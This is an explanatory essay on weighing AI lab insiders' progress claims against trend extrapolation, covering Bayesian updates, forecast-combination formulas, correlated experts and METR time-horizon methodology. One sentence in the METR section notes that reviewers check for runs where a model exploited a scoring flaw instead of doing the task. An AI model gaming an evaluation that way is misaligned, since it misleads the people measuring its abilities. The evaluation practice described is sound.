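# How much weight AI lab insiders' claims about progress deserve against trend extrapolation

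## Insider claims and trend lines as two ways to forecast AI

Forecasts of how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will advance rest mostly on two kinds of evidence. Insiders at the companies that build the leading AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, state what they expect in interviews, blog posts and financial filings. Outside researchers more often use trend extrapolation, which fits a curve to past measurements of AI and extends it. The two methods often agree. When they disagree, a forecaster must decide how far to move an estimate from the trend line toward the insider's claim, and there is no settled rule for doing this.

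### Who counts as an insider

An insider is someone who works at a company building leading AI models and can see results it has not published. The term covers both Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and a first-year researcher there, but the two see different things because companies keep some projects secret from most of their staff. OpenAI's staff also do not have access to Anthropic's internal files. In *How useful is the information you get*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck and Anders guess that a technical employee closes more than half of the knowledge gap between a well-connected outsider and the company's chief executive.

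People who have recently left a company are a borderline case, because they can usually speak more freely than current staff but their knowledge goes stale. Former OpenAI employees wrote or co-wrote two of the most widely read AI forecasts: Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay on the race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), and *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project. Both found readers in national security. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, a university essay hostile to most of this literature, still treats *AI 2027* as a compact statement of fears shared more widely among defence thinkers.

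Officials also encounter such forecasts in the news. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) wrote about experts who think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. The article appeared in Nextgov, a news site for US government technology staff. Nextgov also reported that Senator Jon Ossoff, after winning re-election in November 2026, attacked Silicon Valley "titans" in his victory speech who "warn that the artificial intelligence they're creating risks human extinction".

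Labs also make these claims, in more formal language, to investors, who have to account for them when valuing shares. In early November 2026 Anthropic stated in its S-1, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" a threshold it calls dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and AI is plausibly the cause.

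### Four kinds of progress claim

A progress claim is a public statement by an insider about what AI can do now or will do by some date. These claims come in four kinds, which go wrong in different ways.

A forecast gives a date or a probability for something that has not happened yet. In September 2025, Sam Altman told the German newspaper *Die Welt* that he would be very surprised if by 2030 there were no "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030*, 2026). Altman did not list the things he had in mind, and a pocket calculator already does things that people cannot do, so two honest readers could disagree in 2030 about whether he was right.

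In October 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an AI "research intern" by September 2026. This is a goal, which is weaker evidence of what a company believes than a forecast is, because a company can set a goal it expects to miss in order to focus its staff. But the company also puts money and people behind the goal, which makes the outcome more likely.

A report of the present describes what a model or a company does now. In a public report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly but had not doubled its pace, as Brinsa recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Staff may not be able to measure such a speed-up well, even though claims about what has already happened seem the safest kind. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in an earlier assessment of the risks from automated research.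 METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one, and pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

Insiders sometimes hint at unreleased work without describing it. Altman has said that OpenAI built models more advanced than GPT-5, its main model of 2025, but could not release them because it lacked the infrastructure. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, foxphilip mentions that some insiders have "alluded to" a coming breakthrough, for example in continual learning (models that keep learning after their training ends). Such hints are almost impossible to score because they come with no date or test and leave listeners to guess the details.

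### Compute, benchmarks and time horizons

Trend extrapolation needs a quantity to track, such as compute or benchmark scores. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, usually expressed as a number of arithmetic operations. It measures the effort that goes into a model, but not how good the result is. Researchers measure that with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks scored the same way for every model. The best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. When models score 94%, a benchmark has little room left to distinguish strong models, a condition known as saturation.

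The time horizon, which METR introduced in March 2025, measures an AI model's ability in human working time instead of as a percentage score. For most of its tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and records how long they take. It then runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve for the model's chance of success against task length, and finds the length at which that chance is 50%. A stricter version uses 80%. GPT-5's time horizon on the 50% measure was about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

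METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this number measures how hard a task is. People often misread it as the time a model can work alone, but models typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than a human would. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean GPT-5 could do any two-hour piece of office work. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, a computer can check the answers, and the human professionals used for comparison start with no more background than a new hire would have.

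Trend extrapolation assumes that whatever produced the past curve will keep producing it. In METR's first result, the best model of early 2025 had a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes, and that figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Three more doublings would take 21 months, so the trend implied a horizon of 400 minutes, or 6 hours and 40 minutes, by late 2026. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, which would imply about 32 hours by the same date. Progress was much faster than the seven-month trend predicted. When foxphilip wrote, the longest measured horizon was already 12 hours, and in May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

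Anyone extending a trend has to choose which part of the past to project and what shape of curve to use. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight curve shapes on four measures of AI capability. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, but several accelerating curves fitted each of those three well, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

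### Where the two sources overlap

Insiders look at trend lines too, and some of the most informative ones belong to their companies. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026) put GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, and reported that OpenAI had since gone below 0.8. Pachocki's forecast, based in good part on extending this curve, was that further transformative abilities should appear at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.7, and that an avalanche of advances in pretraining was conceivable as soon as 2027.

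Outsiders then used the same numbers. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain 2026), a METR analysis written with Tom Cunningham, fits two straight lines to the public models in the record. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The acceleration may not be entirely real. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* but does not rule it out, since OpenAI admits that it measured loss on a small amount of text. On December 4 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with his own company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) says that labs rarely share such data, and that they can use loss to forecast how strong a model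 will be after pretraining.

Outside researchers sometimes get access to a lab's internal information. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week study, carried out between August and October 2026, in which a small METR team examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team reviewed internal test results and data on staffing and computing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and dropped to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. The factor of two is therefore based on both a trend line and inside information.

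Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), observes that METR's finding fits both OpenAI's and Anthropic's claims and an extrapolation of visible progress. That agreement deserves some weight, but less than agreement between independent sources would, because the companies and METR were partly looking at the same data. Trend extrapolation is also not always more cautious than insiders' claims. Cotra, writing about the METR assessment, notes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, which is a bolder forecast than Altman's.

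Almost every serious AI forecast uses both insider claims and trend lines, so "insiders or trends" is a poor way to put the question. The forecaster has to decide how much a particular claim, from a particular person, should change an estimate that already accounts for the public trend lines.

### Two opposed views

Some observers would let insiders' claims shift a trend-based forecast a good deal, because insiders have often already used models the public hasn't seen. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, secret for about ten months, according to Buck and Anders. The recent record also favours company leaders. Todd checked forecasts against 18 months of progress up to October 2026 and found that the public, AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting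 world events) had all expected too little. Company leaders had expected slightly too much, and what they promised within six months tended to arrive within six to 18. Inside data can also change a well-informed outsider's mind. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) moved strongly towards shorter timelines after reading METR's assessment of Anthropic, writing that AI was "already much better at AI research than I had realized".

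Others think that insiders mostly repeat public speculation while selling a product. When Altman wrote in 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, IBM's *AI superintelligence* quoted one of the company's own vice presidents, Brent Smolinski, calling the claim "totally exaggerated". Some of the best-known dated predictions have failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by September 2026 and counted one as a hit. The misses included Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. Newly released inside data can also add little to what outsiders already know. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that public information largely explains the bend in OpenAI's loss curve, since outsiders already knew that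 the company had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining and then made several improvements at once. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who have long criticised AI hype, also doubt that insiders know much that others do not.

This disagreement is partly about scoring. AI Forecast Ledger grades each prediction as hit or missed, while Todd measures how far off the date was, so a prediction that comes true a year late can count as a miss under the first method and as fairly accurate under the second. The samples are also small. Five settled forecasts, one of them the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's old prediction about radiologists, are weak evidence about AI company staff in general.

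### What sets the weight of a claim

Three factors affect how much weight an insider's claim deserves. The first is control over the outcome. A claim deserves more weight when the company can make it come true, such as by releasing a model by a certain month, but less when the company also judges whether it has met its own vaguely worded target. The second is the company's choice of what to publish, when and in what words. A claim deserves more weight when publication hurts the company, as Pachocki said of showing competitors OpenAI's loss figures, and less when the company withholds the evidence, as Anthropic did when it redacted most of what METR found most informative for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The third is private information, which adds weight to a claim about the next few months but little to one about 2030, if Buck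 and Anders are right that working inside an AI company is worth about as much as seeing two and a half months into the future.

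## How much one claim should change a forecast

A forecaster who decides that a claim deserves more weight still has to work out how far to move the forecast. This section gives two short calculations for doing so, one for claims that will turn out true or false and one for claims about when something will happen. Both start from the forecast that the public trend implies. The worked examples use invented numbers.

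### Yes-or-no claims

Suppose public trends give a 10% chance that AI will pass some well-defined test within a year, and then a senior employee at a leading lab announces that it will. The announcement is evidence only if insiders are more likely to make it when it is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio measures this: it is the probability of hearing the claim if it is true, divided by the probability of hearing it if it is false. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

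new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 10% forecast is odds of 1:9. If insiders would make a claim 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, the claim multiplies the odds by 80/20, or 4. The odds rise to 4:9, which is 4 chances in 13, or about 31%.

Now suppose that insiders would also make the claim in 60% of the cases where it is false, perhaps because optimism helps them recruit staff and raise money. The likelihood ratio drops to 1.33, and the forecast rises only to about 13%. The speaker's sincerity doesn't affect this calculation, so someone who honestly expects a breakthrough every year has the same low ratio as someone who cynically announces one every year.

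Some hints have a likelihood ratio close to 1. A lab nearly always has a stronger model in development than the one it sells, so Altman was about as likely to say that OpenAI had unreleased models better than GPT-5 whether or not a large jump was coming.

An insider's silence should also change the forecast. In the first example, if an insider had a good opportunity to make the claim and didn't, the forecast should fall from 10% to about 3%, because silence is four times as common when the claim is false as when it is true. With the looser insiders of the second example, it should fall only to about 5%. Silence is easy to overlook because it is rarely reported.

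The rule works only if the claim is definite enough to be true or false, and Altman's forecast for 2030 is not. The starting 10% must also be estimated without using the claim. A forecaster who reached 10% after reading a dozen interviews with lab executives and then updates on the same interviews counts them twice.

### Claims about dates

When an insider names a date, a forecaster must decide how to combine it with the date from the trend. John Bates and Clive Granger published the standard solution in 1969. *The Combination of Forecasts* merged two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and showed that the combination could have a smaller average squared error than either set alone. Bates and Granger objected to picking the better forecast and discarding the other, since the discarded one nearly always contains some useful independent information. It may draw on a variable that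 the other forecast left out, such as test results from an unreleased model, or rest on a different assumption, such as a belief that automated research will speed up progress. They warned that a different assumption does not necessarily improve the combination.

Their formula, applied to an insider and a trend, is:

insider's weight = (sT² − r·sI·sT) / (sI² + sT² − 2r·sI·sT)

The trend gets the rest of the weight. sI is the insider's typical error and sT is the trend's, both after the forecaster has corrected for average bias. The correlation r between the two errors is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall in perfect step. These weights minimize the expected squared error.

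Suppose the trend puts an event 24 months away, with a typical error of 10 months, and an insider predicts it in 10 months. Events at this insider's company have taken about 1.6 times as long as its staff predicted (a later section measures how late real insiders have been), so the forecaster corrects the insider's 10 months to 16. The corrected prediction is typically off by 8 months, and r is 0.5. The numerator is 100 − 40 = 60 and the denominator is 64 + 100 − 80 = 84, so the insider's weight is 0.71. The combined forecast is 18.3 months.

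The correction for lateness matters as much as the weight. With the raw figure of 10 months, the same weight would have produced a forecast of 14.0 months. Progress was faster than METR's original seven-month doubling time implied, so a forecaster using a trend with that kind of record should also move its date earlier before combining it with the claim.

If the insider's typical error is 12 months, the weight falls to 0.32 and the forecast becomes 21.4 months. This insider is less accurate than the trend, but the claim still moves the forecast by more than two months.

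With the insider's error back at 8 months and r at 0.8, the top and bottom of the fraction both equal 36, so the insider's weight is 1, the trend gets none, and the forecast is 16 months. This can happen when the insider's estimate already includes the trend. *Combining Forecasts – Forty Years Later* (Wallis, 2011) describes forecasters who each hold some public and some private information. Suppose the insider starts from the same public trend and adds a private clue that would be off by about 13 months if used alone. Weighting the trend and the clue by the inverse of their squared errors gives an estimate with a typical error of 8 months, and that error has a correlation of 0.8 with the trend's error. Averaging the trend with the insider's 16 months would then count the trend twice.

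An insider's forecast can also deserve no weight. *Too similar to combine?* (Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang, 2023) shows that the less accurate of two forecasts gets no weight when the correlation between their errors equals the smaller error divided by the larger one. If the public trend has an error of 10 months, an insider with an error of 12.5 months and a correlation of 0.8 meets that condition exactly. The insider's forecast is then in effect the public trend with noise added.

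The table keeps the trend at 24 months with an error of 10, and the insider's corrected date at 16 months.

| Insider's typical error (months) | Correlation r | Insider's weight | Combined forecast (months) | Typical error of the combination (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.61 | 19.1 | 6.2 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 18.3 | 7.6 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 16.0 | 8.0 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.41 | 20.7 | 7.7 |
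| 12 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 21.4 | 9.3 |
| 12 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 23.4 | 10.0 |

The more closely the errors of the two forecasts are correlated, the more weight the more accurate one deserves and the less combining them helps. Adding an accurate insider's forecast to the trend would cut the typical error from 10 months to about 6 if their errors were unrelated, but only to 8 at best if the correlation were 0.8.

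The formula becomes unreliable at still higher correlations. With an insider error of 8 months and r at 0.9, the insider's weight is 1.4 and the combined forecast is 12.8 months, earlier than either source's own. At 0.95, the forecast falls to 8 months. Radchenko and colleagues explain that this can be correct in theory, because if both forecasts miss on the same side, the gap between them shows whether the truth is earlier or later. But they also found that at such high correlations, a small error in the estimated correlation changes the weight enormously. The usual remedy is to keep weights between 0 and 1. Radchenko and colleagues got better results from other limits with data from the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters, but choosing limits that way takes a long record, and nobody has one for AI insiders.

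### Where the three factors enter

Private information lowers the insider's typical error, sI. It also lowers the correlation, r, because part of the insider's error now comes from sources other than the public trend. If the insider makes good use of the trend, sI and r fall together. For example, better private information that cuts sI from 8 months to 6 also cuts r from 0.8 to 0.6, and the weight stays at 1.

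Private information can lower sI more for near events than for distant ones. Buck and Anders guess that inside access is worth about two and a half months of foresight. If so, it can greatly improve a forecast about next quarter's model but barely reduce a 10-month error on a date two years away. They add that two months of information may come to contain far more if progress accelerates. Inside access also helps less with claims about the whole industry than with claims about the speaker's own company.

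If a company publicises its hopeful forecasts and keeps the gloomy ones to itself, its public forecasts will be too early on average. The correction for past lateness removes this bias if it is steady. If the bias grows before a share sale and shrinks afterwards, the correction will be wrong in both periods, and the remaining error goes into sI. In the yes-or-no calculation, the same policy makes the claim more likely when it is false, which lowers the likelihood ratio. Private conversations are partly filtered too, since the lab researchers Buck knows through AI safety work usually pass on only what their employers would approve of.

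Competition for attention can distort a forecast even when no company policy is involved. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, describes an analysis of forecasting contests in which only the winner gets a prize. The best strategy in such a contest is to exaggerate one's private information and play down what everybody knows. This exaggeration made the average of all the entries more accurate because it made them more varied. Public debate about AI resembles such a contest in some ways, since the person who called a breakthrough early gets the credit. But a forecaster weighing a single insider's claim gets the exaggeration without the benefit of averaging, and so has reason to shrink the gap between the insider's date and the trend before giving the claim any weight.

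Insiders who control an outcome can change when it happens, but both calculations assume that the timing doesn't depend on what anyone predicts. If a company announces a model for June and moves 200 people onto the project to meet the date, the trend's 24-month estimate assumes less effort than the company is now making. The forecaster should first revise the trend forecast for the extra effort and only then combine it with the claim.

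When the company making a claim also judges whether it has met its target, forecasters need two separate calculations. The claim might have a likelihood ratio of 10 for the proposition that the company will declare the target met, but barely more than 1 for the proposition that the model can do what an outsider would take the target to mean.

### Ten employees are not ten witnesses

Suppose ten employees of one company make the yes-or-no claim from the first example. If all ten are repeating the conclusion of one internal presentation, the nine claims after the first add nothing, and the forecast should stay at 31%. A forecaster who treated the claims as independent would multiply ten ratios of 4, get a ratio of more than a million, and go from 10% to near certainty.

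For numerical forecasts there is a formula for the cases in between. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of correlated sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limit tends to be remarkably low. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, give the result for J experts who are equally accurate and equally correlated:

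equivalent number of independent experts = J / (1 + (J − 1) × r)

If the correlation between employees' forecast errors is 0.8, ten employees' forecasts are worth about 1.2 independent ones, and a thousand would still be worth less than 1.25. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) describes what one more correlated expert adds as "usually very little".

Broomell and Budescu also report an experiment in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its annual advertising pages from the same five pieces of information. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60, which would make the 13 worth about 1.6 independent forecasters. Studies of doctors, economists and sports forecasters found correlations between 0.76 and 0.97. These figures probably overstate the problem, because the formula uses the correlation between forecasters' errors,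 and good forecasters also agree when they are right.

Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, measured forecast errors in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1968 to 2023. Averaging 5 to 10 forecasters captured most of the available gain in accuracy. Even with larger groups, the mean squared error levelled off at about 80% of a single forecaster's for economic growth and 60% for inflation. Colleagues at one AI lab see the same test results and sit in the same meetings, so they have more reason to make the same errors than members of a national survey do.

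An eleventh employee's claim should therefore change the forecast less than a claim from someone with different information, even if that person is less accurate. Two insiders from rival labs can justify a forecast further from the trend than either of their own. Suppose each starts from the public trend of 24 months, adds a separate private clue of the quality described earlier, and arrives at 16 months. Their average is also 16, but Wallis, following Granger, shows that such an average gives the public information too much weight, because both forecasts contain it. Counting the trend once and each clue once gives a combined forecast of about 12 months. The clues overlap in practice, since rival labs use similar methods and hear gossip about each other, so the forecast should be between 12 and 16 months.

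Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reprinted a statement signed by people from several AI companies, including the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. It says that the leading companies believe they "could be close to automating AI research". Because the signatories have seen different internal results, their agreement is stronger evidence than signatures from a single company would be. But they all endorsed the same text, and "could be close" is vague enough that many of them might have signed it even if automation were years away.

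### Small records and simple averages

Nobody knows sI, sT or r precisely for AI forecasts, because few predictions have been settled so far. If a forecaster estimates an insider's typical error at 8 months from five past cases, and the errors follow a bell curve, the 95% range for the true typical error runs from about 5 to 23 months. With r at 0.5 and the trend's typical error at 10 months, the weight on the insider's claim could then be anywhere from about 1 to about 0.

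Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues show in *The forecast combination puzzle* that if the weight is estimated independently of the forecasts, uncertainty in it raises the combination's squared error by the variance of the weight times the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. In the first example about dates, the ideal weight gives a typical error of 7.6 months, and a plain average of 16 and 24 months gives 7.8. An uncertainty of about 0.2 in the weight is enough to erase that small advantage, and a weight estimated from five cases is far more uncertain than that.

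This helps explain why simple averages do so well. Wang and colleagues found repeated evidence that equal weights match or beat elaborate schemes. In the M4 forecasting competition, with its 100,000 data series, a simple equal-weight combination came third on yearly data. When past data are scarce, Wang and colleagues recommend either a simple average or weights that ignore the correlation between errors. Simulations in Smith and Wallis (2009), *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, supported ignoring the correlation, and Timmermann (2006), in *Forecast Combinations*, also reported that simple schemes that do so often win. Ignoring the correlation changes the results of the worked examples from 18.3 and 21.4 months to 19.1 and 20.7, while the plain average gives 20 in both cases.

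Wang and colleagues add that sudden changes in the process that generates the data hurt fitted weights more than equal weights. This matters for AI because the speed of progress appears to have changed within the past year, so an insider's record from 2024 may be a poor guide to 2027.

Equal weights can also make a forecast worse. Consider the insider who only adds noise to the public trend, with a typical error of 12.5 months and a correlation of 0.8 with the trend's error. A plain average of the two has a typical error of 10.7 months, compared with 10 for the trend alone. Before averaging, a forecaster needs some reason to think the insider knows something the trend does not already reflect.

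## How trend extrapolation works and where it goes wrong

The calculations above took the trend's date and its typical error as given, but both depend on what the forecaster chooses to measure, which years they fit and where they start the line. These choices can move a forecast date by years.

### Compute

Chips cost money and companies order them years ahead, so compute is easier to project than test results. Forecasters plot the compute used to train each leading model against its release date and fit a straight line, using a logarithmic scale, on which equal steps represent equal multiplications. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's early-2026 data, cites an estimate by Whitfill and colleagues that compute has grown three- to fourfold a year. At the higher rate, compute would grow 256-fold in four years.

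Cost limits how long such a trend can continue. If a dollar buys 40% more compute each year, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $67 billion after those four years. The essay predicts that the scale-up will last only a few more years, because continuing it after 2030 would cost trillions. Some lab insiders used to conclude that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work) would arrive either during the scale-up or many years after it.

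Turning a compute projection into a capability forecast requires an estimate of how much compute the capability needs. In a 2020 draft report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, based such estimates on "biological anchors", such as the computation performed by a brain or by evolution. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 10²⁴ in the billion seconds, roughly 30 years, that a person takes to mature. Repeating evolution would take about 10⁴¹ operations. Cotra assigned probabilities to these anchors and several in between, then estimated when a developer could afford the required compute, allowing for better algorithms. The median estimate was around 2050, and in 2022 Cotra moved it to about 2040.

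Cotra's forecast has 17 orders of magnitude between its lowest and highest anchors, and its assumption about the speed of algorithmic progress also caused a large error. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years. In 2024, Epoch AI researchers estimated that the halving time for language models had been about eight months. Over five years, halving every two and a half years cuts the compute needed by a factor of 4, while halving every eight months cuts it by a factor of about 180. After five years, a forecaster using the slower rate would have overestimated the compute needed by a factor of about 45.

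Multiplying fourfold annual growth in compute by the faster rate of algorithmic progress gives about elevenfold annual growth in effective compute. At that rate, a thousandfold error in the estimate of how much compute the brain needs would move the forecast date by only about three years.

A newer method uses the past relationship between compute and test results instead of comparisons with the brain. Until 2024, METR's time horizons grew about as fast as training compute, at three to four times a year. According to *METR Time Horizons*, horizons then began growing about tenfold a year, but compute growth did not speed up to match. A forecaster relying on the old relationship would have expected horizons to grow about 12-fold over two years, whereas the new rate meant 100-fold. *METR Time Horizons* credits reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its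 successes. Companies could expand this quickly because it began as a small part of their compute use. The author therefore expected growth to return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share.

### Benchmark scores and log-odds

A straight line through percentage scores eventually passes 100%, which makes no sense. Scores also tend to follow an S-shaped curve. A steadily improving model first solves a few easy problems, then many of middling difficulty in quick succession, and then slowly works through the hardest. Forecasters straighten the curve by converting each score p to log-odds:

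log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

On a log-odds scale, a score of 50% becomes 0, 2% becomes −3.89 and 98% becomes +3.89. Going from 2% to 4% is nearly as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. Todd cites not appreciating this as one reason for having forecast too little progress in early 2025.

FrontierMath shows how much an extrapolation depends on its starting point. The record was 2% when Epoch AI launched the benchmark in November 2024, and 25.2% after OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 the following month. By the end of 2025 it was 40.7%, or −0.38 in log-odds. Each row of the table extends the line from one of the two starting scores through 40.7% a year later.

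| Starting score, late 2024 | Log-odds at start | Gain during 2025 | Line's value, September 2026 | Line's value, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | −3.89 | 3.52 | 91% | 96% |
| 25.2% | −1.09 | 0.71 | 54% | 58% |

The two starting scores are only weeks apart. Someone who thought o3 was a one-off jump caused by a new kind of training had reason to use the flatter line, while someone who expected more such jumps had reason to use the steeper one. The scores alone could not show which view was right. The best score reached 94% by September 2026, slightly above even the steep line.

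This comparison is flawed because the benchmark changed between the two scores. FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate problems to ones suitable for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level mathematics. The 40.7% covers Tiers 1 to 3, and Todd treats the 94% as a later point in the same series. But in May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* explains that a corrected version, released on June 12, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The corrected version has 295 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 43 in Tier 4.

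If a third of the original problems had wrong reference answers, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 67%. The scores of 2%, 25.2% and 40.7% would then correspond to about 3%, 38% and 61% of the sound problems. Lines redrawn from these figures reach 76% and 97% in September 2026, so the actual 94% falls between them. This correction is rough because it assumes that models got none of the faulty problems right and that the faults were spread evenly over easy and hard problems. The corrected figures still support the steeper line, but they no longer suggest that progress was even faster.

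### When a benchmark fills up

By autumn 2026 the harder problems had also stopped separating the best models. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model scored 98% on the corrected FrontierMath Tier 4, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, and described all three tests as saturated.

With 43 problems, a score of 98% means missing one. Missing two would lower the log-odds from 3.7 to 3.0, a drop about as large as the flatter line's gain in all of 2025, and getting everything right would make the log-odds infinite. A few errors in the answer key also make high scores unreliable, since a benchmark with 2% wrong answers cannot reliably measure anything above 98%. Scores this high can show that a model is at least as strong as the test requires, but a slope fitted to them is a poor measure of the rate of progress.

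Harder replacement benchmarks solve the measurement problem, but they have no earlier scores from which to estimate a yearly rate of progress. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, Burnham describes a new test of 68 problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, all still open in August 2026, which an AI system must prove or disprove within a fixed budget. AI progress may also affect scores on unsolved problems differently from scores on problems with known answers.

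Another remedy is to combine many benchmarks into one scale for comparing models over time, as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* does, so the series can continue after any single test saturates. The index still measures only the kinds of work its tests contain. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI gave its own staff's work tasks to six models, including the two at the top of the index, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

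### How METR arrives at a time horizon

Time horizons have no maximum score because they measure tasks by human working time, which has no upper limit. METR generally gives its human testers the same instructions and tools as the AI and asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which one very slow tester raises less than they would an ordinary mean. Where no reliable timing exists, METR uses expert estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

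Each model then gets six separate runs at every task, up to a limit on time and text. Reviewers look for runs in which the model exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which amounts to a straight line in log-odds:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × log₂(H / t)

Here p is the chance of success, t the task's length in human time, and H the 50% time horizon. The slope b is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. If a model's H is four hours and b is 0.7, the formula gives a 20% chance on a 16-hour task and an 80% chance on a one-hour task, so the model's 80% time horizon is one hour. METR plots the logarithm of H against release date for the models that led the field, and the slope of that line gives the doubling time.

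The curve is an average that hides a lot of variation. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's revised test suite, Time Horizon 1.1, showed in early 2026 how much measured time horizons depend on the choice of tasks. METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, raising the total from 170 to 228, and increased the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. GPT-5's measured horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, which made the trend line steeper. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and since 2024 from 109 to 89. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR had reused its original estimates for the oldest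 models.

An outside analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), carried the uncertainty in human completion times through to the final estimates. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were much less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers raised or lowered them by a factor of 2.3.

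Such an error shifts the whole line up or down without changing its slope, so a forecaster can trust the speed of growth more than the current level. But a level that is wrong by a factor of 2.3 changes the date on which the line reaches a given horizon by almost five months if horizons double every four months, and by more than eight if they double every seven. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR assigned stronger testers to the harder tasks, which would change the slope.

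Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, difficulty barely increased between two and 30 minutes of human time, and rose almost linearly with the logarithm elsewhere. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one far more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

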